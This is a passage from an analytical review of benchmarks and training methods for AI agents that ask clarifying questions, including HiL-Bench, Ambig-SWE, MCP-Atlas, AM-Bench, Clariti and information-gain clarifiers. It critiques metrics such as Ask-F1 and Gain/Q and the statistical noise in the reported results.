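| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 32% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 55% | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 20% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 0.8% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22% | 0.7% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 0.1% | 5% |

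The prediction is close for the three models with the highest recall and far too low for those with the lowest. GPT-5.4 solved about 20 times as many tasks as predicted. Differences in the number of blockers per task can't explain this gap, because even if every task had only three blockers, the prediction for GPT-5.4 would be below 4%.

The most likely reason is that resolved blockers are spread unevenly, because an agent may ask several good questions on some tasks and none on others. GPT-5.4's 17% success rate counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so between 6% and 17% of its individual runs succeeded. Even if it resolved every blocker in 17% of its runs, that would be consistent with an overall recall of 23%. Its average of 1.7 questions per task could come from many runs with no questions and a few with five or six.

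Guessing is another possible reason. If GPT-5.4 correctly guesses 35% of the values it doesn't ask about, its predicted success is about 17%, which matches the actual figure. An agent that guessed as well but had no question tool would solve about 4% of tasks in three runs, within the 5% that Trinh and colleagues allow when selecting tasks. Their check on whole tasks therefore can't exclude guessing at this rate, although their reviewers are supposed to reject guessable blockers. But if Claude Opus 4.6 guessed equally well, its predicted success would be 67%, far above the 39% it achieved. Guessing could explain both models' results only if Claude Opus 4.6 guessed much less often or failed to use many of the answers it received.

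The close match for Claude Opus 4.6 may be a coincidence. Suppose it resolves 90% of the blockers on half of the tasks and 32% on the other half. Its overall recall is still 61%, but its predicted success rises from 36% to 50%. Its actual success rate of 39% would then mean that it often had every answer and still failed. The calculation can't distinguish this agent from one that is equally likely to resolve a blocker on every task and uses its answers almost perfectly. A recall of 61% could mean that the agent resolves every blocker in 61% of runs, or that it leaves at least one open in every run.

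GPT-5.4's results show that recall alone can be a poor guide to task success. The model resolved 27% of the blockers in code-repair tasks and 23% in database tasks, and the code-repair tasks had slightly fewer blockers. Yet it solved 1% of the code-repair tasks and 17% of the database tasks. Code repair is harder even with full information, but this explains only a small part of the difference, because GPT-5.4 solved 67% of the code-repair tasks when nothing was missing. Either the blockers it resolved were spread more thinly across the code-repair tasks, or it made worse use of the answers.

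### Equal information, unequal success

Unlike HiL-Bench, Ambig-SWE does not guarantee that agents can usually finish its tasks once they have the answers, so its success rates depend much more on coding ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user (embedding distances of 0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet solved 39.6% of issues and Haiku 26.8%. The difference is too large to be chance with 500 issues, but it largely disappears when each model's success rate is divided by its success rate with full information.

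Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B, two of the other models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested, fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 both reached about 80% of their full-information success. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained more information than they did (0.171) and reached 89%, while Llama 3.1 70B obtained less (0.101) and reached 54%. Among these four models, those that obtained more information came closer to their own full-information success, which differed between models.

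Deepseek-v2 is an exception. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe its information gain as comparable to that of the Claude Sonnet models, but its success rate was only 59% of what it achieved with full information. It may have used the answers poorly or obtained a lot of text that didn't help. The embedding distance doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A rank correlation would not have shown the mismatch between the two Claude models, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 is ahead of Claude Haiku 3.5 on both measures. It leads by only 0.001 on one but by 13 points on the other. Similarly, the 0.96 correlation in HiL-Bench means that models with higher recall mostly solved more tasks, but it doesn't show how many more tasks a given improvement in recall would bring.

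### Improvement per question

Pu and colleagues connect questions to success more directly, by dividing the improvement in an agent's score by the number of questions it asked:

Gain/Q = (score with a user − score without) / total questions asked

The score can be pass@3 or the average share of checkpoints passed. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions, and being able to ask raised its checkpoint score by 23.3 points. Its Gain/Q is therefore 23.3/186, or 0.13.

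Gain/Q divides the average gain per run (23.3 points) by the total number of questions in all 300 runs (186, from three runs of each of 100 variants). The result is about an eighth of a point, but this is not how much each question improves a run. If Pu and colleagues had run each variant only once, the expected gain would have been the same, but the agent would have asked about 62 questions and Gain/Q would have been 0.38. Adding variants would also change Gain/Q, because it depends on the size of the experiment.

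Dividing by the average number of questions per run removes this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.62 questions per run, so it gained about 38 points per question. The next table gives both versions for all five models on MCP-Atlas. For the other four models, the question total is the number of runs with questions times the average number of questions in those runs.

| Model | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score | Gain/Q | Gain per question within a run |
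|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 162 | 21.0 | 0.13 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 139 | 17.1 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 | 23.1 | 0.11 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 484 | 22.8 | 0.05 | 14 |

Both versions rank the models in the same order because every model has the same number of runs. Within one benchmark, Gain/Q can therefore show that GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Opus 4.5 for about the same benefit. Comparing values between benchmarks is less reliable. For example, the office tasks have 85 variants instead of 100, which alone raises Gain/Q by about 18%.

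A high Gain/Q doesn't mean that an agent asks enough, because it is an average over all questions and doesn't show whether the next one is worth asking. With the note about a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no note, it asked 62 more questions and gained 6.6 more points, yet Gain/Q rounds to 0.13 in both cases. With the note about a user who was busy but available, it asked 55 more questions than with no note and gained only another half a point.

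The numerator is also noisy. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, so the user can't have told it anything. Yet in the runs with a user, its checkpoint score was 7.0 points higher and its pass@3 was one point lower. Chance differences between runs are the simpler explanation, though having the question tool might have changed how it worked.

The other three models' checkpoint scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 4.9 to 8.1 points, so their gains look much like those of a model that never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest checkpoint Gain/Q on that benchmark (0.15), but only because its 4.9-point gain is divided by roughly 33 questions. Its pass@3 didn't change, whereas GPT-5.2's rose by 22 points, which is much harder to attribute to noise.

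The highest Gain/Q that Pu and colleagues report has a similarly weak basis. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.24 for pass@3 on office tasks, which they present as a sign that selective questions bring more value. The improvement was 4.8 points, or four more variants out of 85, and the ratio implies only about 20 questions. If two of the four were lucky, its Gain/Q would be 0.12. Because Gain/Q divides by the number of questions, a few lucky runs can make an agent that asks very little look extremely efficient.

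### What would the answers have been worth?

Nobody replied to the agents in *AM-Bench*, so their runs contain no gain from answers. The benchmark estimates one instead, using the success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. For each run on an incomplete task, let C be 1 if the agent asked the user for information or permission and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded, which requires both completing the task and respecting its constraints. F is the average success in the matching full-information runs. If the agent asked, the estimate replaces the run's result with F, and otherwise it keeps J:

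estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Subtracting J from this leaves C × (F − J). The estimated gain g is the average over all runs:

g = E[C × (F − J)] = ask rate × average of (F − J) in the runs where the agent asked

For example, if an agent solved a task in two of three complete runs, a run in which it asks a question and fails contributes two-thirds. A run without a question contributes nothing, even if the agent needed help.

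| Affected information | Actual success | Ask rate | Estimated gain (points) | Gain per run with a request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 50 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 | 76 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 | 56 |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 | 62 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 | 53 |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 65 |

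(The last column is the estimated gain divided by the ask rate.)

The gain is largest for missing goals, at 24.1 points, and is only 3.2 points for missing constraints. Most of this difference comes from how often agents asked. A request added an estimated 76 points in a run with a missing goal and 65 in a run with missing constraints, but agents made more than six times as many requests when the goal was missing. No run with missing constraints succeeded, while 76.5% of the complete runs did. If agents had asked in every run, the estimated gain for missing constraints would have been 76.5 points, so the 3.2-point gain doesn't mean that answers about constraints have little value.

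Agents succeeded half as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, but the estimate is higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%). Frequent asking causes this reversal, since an agent is more likely to get help if the user leaves out the goal than if the user states it vaguely.

The estimate assumes that the user's reply supplies everything missing from the task and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known from the start. Of the four stages, it measures asking and treats question quality and use of the answer as perfect. A vague question therefore gets the same credit as a precise one, as does a request made after the agent has opened a protected file, which no reply could undo.

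Pu and colleagues' MCP-Atlas runs allow a rough test of this assumption because their simulated user did reply. GPT-5.2 is the best case because it asked in 97% of runs. Its average checkpoint score was 39.7% without a user and 84.7% on the complete tasks, so the *AM-Bench* formula predicts a gain of 0.97 × 45.0, or about 44 points. The actual gain was 22.8 points. Pu and colleagues chose the tasks partly for GPT-5.2's earlier success on them, which may have inflated the 84.7%, but the formula would still predict a gain of about 34 points if that score were ten points lower.

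For the other four models, the actual gain was between 73% and 96% of the prediction, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent question counts is used in the formula. Those percentages are probably too high, because the formula uses the average loss over all variants, while agents tend to ask more on the variants where the loss is greatest.

Some conclusions would hold even if the estimate were far off. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete task, agents in the Codex harness succeeded 2.3 points more often than agents in NullClaw. Adding the estimated gains from answers puts NullClaw 6.4 points ahead, because its agents asked far more often. If real answers produced the same fraction of the estimated gain in both harnesses, NullClaw would lead once that fraction exceeded about 26%. But if agents in NullClaw ask more often because they ask about less important things, the fraction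 would be lower for NullClaw, and Codex might stay ahead. Testing this would require running both harnesses with a user who replies.

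## Does improving one stage raise task success?

Models that resolve more blockers also tend to solve more tasks, but comparing models can't show whether better questions cause the higher success rate. Researchers can test this by changing how an agent handles one stage, keeping the other stages the same and measuring task success again. Adding an instruction that made GPT-5.5 ask more in the Codex harness was a rough version of this experiment.

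Several teams have since made more targeted changes. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to repeat the behaviour that earns a higher reward. A gain can be credited to one stage only if the later stages stayed the same. Comparing how many questions the agent asked before and after the change also helps, because an agent can improve by asking either more questions or better ones.

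### Rewarding questions that resolve blockers

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks and tested it on 30 others, with separate training for database and code-repair tasks. They found Ask-F1 too sparse to use directly as a reward, so they gave the model feedback on each question. A question that targets a blocker earns 0.3, while one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker costs 0.1. At the end of the run, the model also receives the share of blockers it has resolved:

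reward = 0.3 × hits − 0.1 × (misses + repeats) + blockers resolved / all blockers

(The last term is set to zero if the model finds no blocker, supposedly to stop it from learning never to ask. The share is already zero in that case, so this rule changes nothing.)

On a task with four blockers, a hit is worth 0.3 + 1/4 = 0.55. If a question has a probability p of hitting an unresolved blocker, its expected reward is 0.55p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when

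p > 0.1 / 0.65 = 15%

Under Ask-F1, another question raises the expected score when its chance of getting an answer is more than half the current score. The training reward therefore favors some questions that would lower the expected Ask-F1 of any agent scoring above about 31%, which includes six of the ten models on the HiL-Bench leaderboard. Under that reward, an agent that needed 25 questions to get four answers would gain 2.2 for the answers and lose 2.1 for the other 21 questions, so it would still earn slightly more than one that asked nothing.

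The table gives the results on the held-out tasks. Trinh and colleagues report that precision and recall rose in both domains, but they plot them without giving exact values.

| Tested on | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | Tasks solved (pass@3) | 11% | – | 24% |
| Code repair | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
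| Code repair | Tasks solved (pass@3) | 1% | – | 7% |

The reward doesn't depend on solving the task, so the extra solved tasks are better evidence of causation than the correlation across models. But with 30 test tasks, a rise of 13 points is about four tasks and a rise of 6 points is about two. Even if the model gained four tasks and lost none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. The percentages aren't multiples of 1/30, so they are presumably averages over several evaluations, which reduces the noise between runs but doesn't add tasks.

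The later stages weren't fixed either, because the same model asks the questions and writes the code. Training might have changed how it writes queries or uses answers. Those changes probably explain little of the gain, since the reward never depended on a correct query. Running the model with full information before and after training would settle this.

Precision rose, so the model must have asked better questions. It may also have asked many more, which the reward encourages. Before training, its Ask-F1 on code repair was so low that either precision or recall must have been 4% or less. Without question counts, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking more questions and how much from asking better ones.

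Training on one domain produced a little under half of the Ask-F1 gain in the other. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. It could also have learned something simpler that works in both domains, such as using the question tool at all, or learned which phrasings the Llama model behind ask_human() accepts. The Llama model provided the reward in training, scored the questions in the test and supplied the answers, so learning those phrasings would raise both Ask-F1 and task success. Testing the trained model with a different judge, or with people, would show how much of the improvement remains.

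### Which missing information matters most

The HiL-Bench reward treats every blocker as equally valuable, which is reasonable when an agent has to resolve all of them. In ordinary software issues, some details matter more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, therefore measured the value of different kinds of information before designing a reward. (Vijayvargiya and Neubig also worked on Ambig-SWE.)

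Researchers read annotators' notes on 112 badly underspecified issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified three times, leaving out different categories. A coding agent attempted 700 of these rewrites with no one to ask. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

To estimate how much each category contributes, the researchers used Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the categories one at a time. Each one raises or lowers the chance of success by some amount, which depends on what the agent already knows. The Shapley value of a category is its average contribution over every possible order:

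Shapley value = average over all orders of (success with the category and everything revealed before it − success with only what was revealed before it)

Suppose an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the implementation details, 30% with only the error message, 25% with only the details, and 45% with both. The error message adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 15. The details add 5 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their value is 10. The two values add up to 25 points, the full rise from 20% to 45%.

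Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained models to predict success from the categories of information present in an issue, rather than running the agent on every combination. They then averaged each category's absolute Shapley values. Error information had the highest average (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036) had the lowest.

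Because the researchers rewrote the issues at random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of issues that happened to lack different details. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers call the order indicative. The values are also averages of absolute sizes, so they show how far a category moves the prediction but not whether it helps.

The researchers argue that the information people most often omit isn't the information agents need most. According to their text, 65% of the underspecified issues lack expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but their table reverses these two percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most valuable category, which contradicts much of their argument. Version and environment details would still support it, since they were missing from only 3% of issues but had the third-highest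 value.

### Which questions a user can answer

Asking an important question doesn't help the agent if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then classified each question as answerable if only the complete issue contained the information, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, or unanswerable if neither version did.

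Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see or do, such as sharing a stack trace, giving a Python version or running a command. Unanswerable questions more often concerned the software's internals, such as the order in which its layers run. The differences were modest, with median effect sizes of 0.07 to 0.11.

The complete issue only roughly reflects what its author knows. Most developers can look up their Python version, but a question about it counts as unanswerable if the original issue never mentioned it.

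The reward combines both findings with two checks against lazy questions:

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions about the same issue or different ones. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the complete issue. Relevance is the average weight of the questions' categories, with weights based on the Shapley values. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward, because redundant questions could otherwise easily pass as answerable.

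Every part of this reward is a share or an average, so none of it works like recall. A second good question adds to this reward only if it is better than the first, whereas in HiL-Bench it always adds to the reward.

### Training only the part that asks

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used this reward to train Clariti, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions. A separate coding agent, built on the 36-billion-parameter Seed OSS model, receives the answers and does all the coding. The coding agent never changes, which makes this a cleaner experiment than the one in HiL-Bench. They also trained with one judge (Qwen3 32B) and evaluated with another (GPT-5), so Clariti couldn't score well just by fitting the first judge's biases.

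The table shows the results on 250 incomplete issues, ordered from fewest solved to most. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, so its values are approximate.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Answerable questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | – | – | 22.4% |
| Clariti before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 38% | 0.6 | 24.2% |
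| Clariti, no reward for answerability | 2.5 | 34% | 0.9 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 34% | 1.8 | 29.6% |
| Clariti, no reward for relevance | 2.2 | 39% | 0.9 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 1.9 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 37% | 1.1 | 36.8% |
| Complete issue, no questions | – | – | – | 41.6% |

With Clariti's questions, the agent solved 36 more issues than with none, too many to put down to chance. The researchers report that the agent reached 88% of its performance on complete issues. The questions recovered 75% of the performance lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2 points).

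Clariti asked better questions than GPT-5. It asked 41% fewer and got fewer answers, yet the agent solved about as many issues with Clariti's questions as with GPT-5's (92 against 89). In an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, Clariti asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, a question few users could answer.

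Clariti's 12.6-point gain over its own starting point is less clear evidence. Reinforcement learning also doubled the number of questions it asked, from 1.5 to 3.0 per issue, so some of the gain may come from asking more. Training the version from before reinforcement learning to ask three questions per issue, or limiting the later version to an average of 1.5, would help show how much.

Removing the reward for answerability cut success to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this to mean that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 Nano raised success by 7 points with the same 34%. The version without a relevance reward got about as many answers as the version without an answerability reward, from slightly fewer questions, and the agent solved 32.0% of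 the issues. Neither published question score explains the difference between the two versions, as relevance was slightly higher in the less successful one. The difference is 19 issues, and chance could account for a good part of it.

The kinds of question changed too.

| Category | Weight in the reward | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 | Clariti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
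| Implementation details | 0.184 | 29.9% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 11.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 24.7% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 24.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Clariti asked far more about errors, as intended, but less than either GPT model about implementation details, which have the second-highest weight. The reward for answerability may have discouraged questions about implementation, because someone who reports a bug often doesn't know how to fix it.

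All 250 issues were incomplete, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent notices that information is missing. Clariti asked nothing about one issue for which GPT-5 wrote only unanswerable questions. This shows that Clariti can avoid asking poor questions, but not that it can recognise a complete issue. The researchers also found that Clariti was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps that can only be seen by understanding the code.

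### Rewarding a reduction in uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question according to how much the answer helps a model predict the user's true goal. Because the researchers know that goal, they don't need a list of blockers or categories to calculate the reward. They worked with τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents use tools to change orders or flight bookings.

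A small model, the clarifier, watches a separate agent. After each tool call, it either asks the user a question or lets the agent continue. During training, the researchers calculate how probable the clarifier finds a written statement of the user's goal, first without the question and answer and then with them:

reward = (log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

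Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, meaning the exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable (e^0.15 = 1.16, assuming natural logarithms). The reward is zero if the model says nothing, and a question that only adds distracting text can make it negative. The reward includes no penalty for taking the user's time, so in principle any question expected to help at all is worth asking.

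This reward would be easy to exploit with a generous user, who might reveal the whole goal in reply to a vague question. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulated user that reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

A clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on retail tasks, then tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent, Qwen3-8B, stayed the same throughout.

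| Clarifier | Questions per task | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Trained on an LLM judge's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Trained only to make the goal probable after the answer | 2.4 | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| Trained on the full reward | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
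| None, but the agent has the user's full intent | 0 | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% |

Training the clarifier cut the number of questions by more than two-thirds and raised task success by 2.9 points, so the improvement can't come from asking more. Because the clarifier also chooses when to ask, better timing and better wording could both have contributed.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because missing information barely lowers this agent's success. Full intent raised its average success by only 2.6 points, so most failures must have other causes. On airline tasks, the trained clarifier beat full intent by 1.3 points, which is less than one task. Chance is a simpler explanation for that lead than Deng and colleagues' suggestion that receiving details gradually keeps the agent from being overwhelmed.

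As described, the last two trained versions should learn the same behaviour, yet their average success differs by 5 points. One optimises the probability of the goal after the answer, and the other optimises that probability minus its value before the question. The training method samples several candidate questions for the same conversation and scores each one relative to the group's average. The probability before the question is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it shouldn't change the relative scores. Either the two versions differed in some other way, or chance differences between training runs are larger than the gain from the clarifier.

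The results with other agents are more convincing. Deng and colleagues paired the trained clarifier with five agents, and success rose for every agent in both domains. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. The gain was 1.4 points on retail and 5.4 on airline. Airline counts for half of the average, although it has fewer than half as many tasks as retail. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most (6.4 points), but it gained almost as much (6.3 points) with an untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier. For this agent, training mainly reduced the number of questions, from 2.7 per task to 0.7.

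In a further test, they forced the clarifier to ask and varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. That peak is above the 17.8% the clarifier reached when it wasn't forced to ask, so more questions may have helped this agent, up to a point, and a clarifier trained to be selective may stop too soon. But the peak is also above the score with full intent, another sign that these small differences are unreliable.

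Researchers can also improve the choice of questions without training. Suri and colleagues choose questions while the agent works, based on which tool parameters are still uncertain. They report 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks than other methods, with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Asking more questions can't explain that gain, but higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the agent completes more tasks.

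### Giving detection to a separate agent

In *Ask or Assume?*, the system that uses a separate agent for detecting missing information solved 69.4% of the underspecified issues, while a single agent solved 61.2%. If both figures cover all 500 issues, the difference is 41 issues. The abstract describes this result as closing the gap with agents that received complete instructions, which could mean either eliminating the gap or only narrowing it.

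The design aims to improve noticing, but unlike Clariti's experiment, it doesn't hold the later stages fixed. It also divides the work differently and has a second agent attending to the task, and either change might help the coding agent write better code. Researchers could test this by giving both systems complete issues. If the two-agent system still led by 8 points, better detection would explain little of its lead.

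Researchers also can't tell from a higher resolve rate whether the system asked more questions or better ones. To separate these, they could let the detecting agent decide when to ask but give both systems the same prepared questions and answers. If the systems' resolve rates still differed more on incomplete issues than on complete ones, the extra difference would come mainly from asking at the right time.
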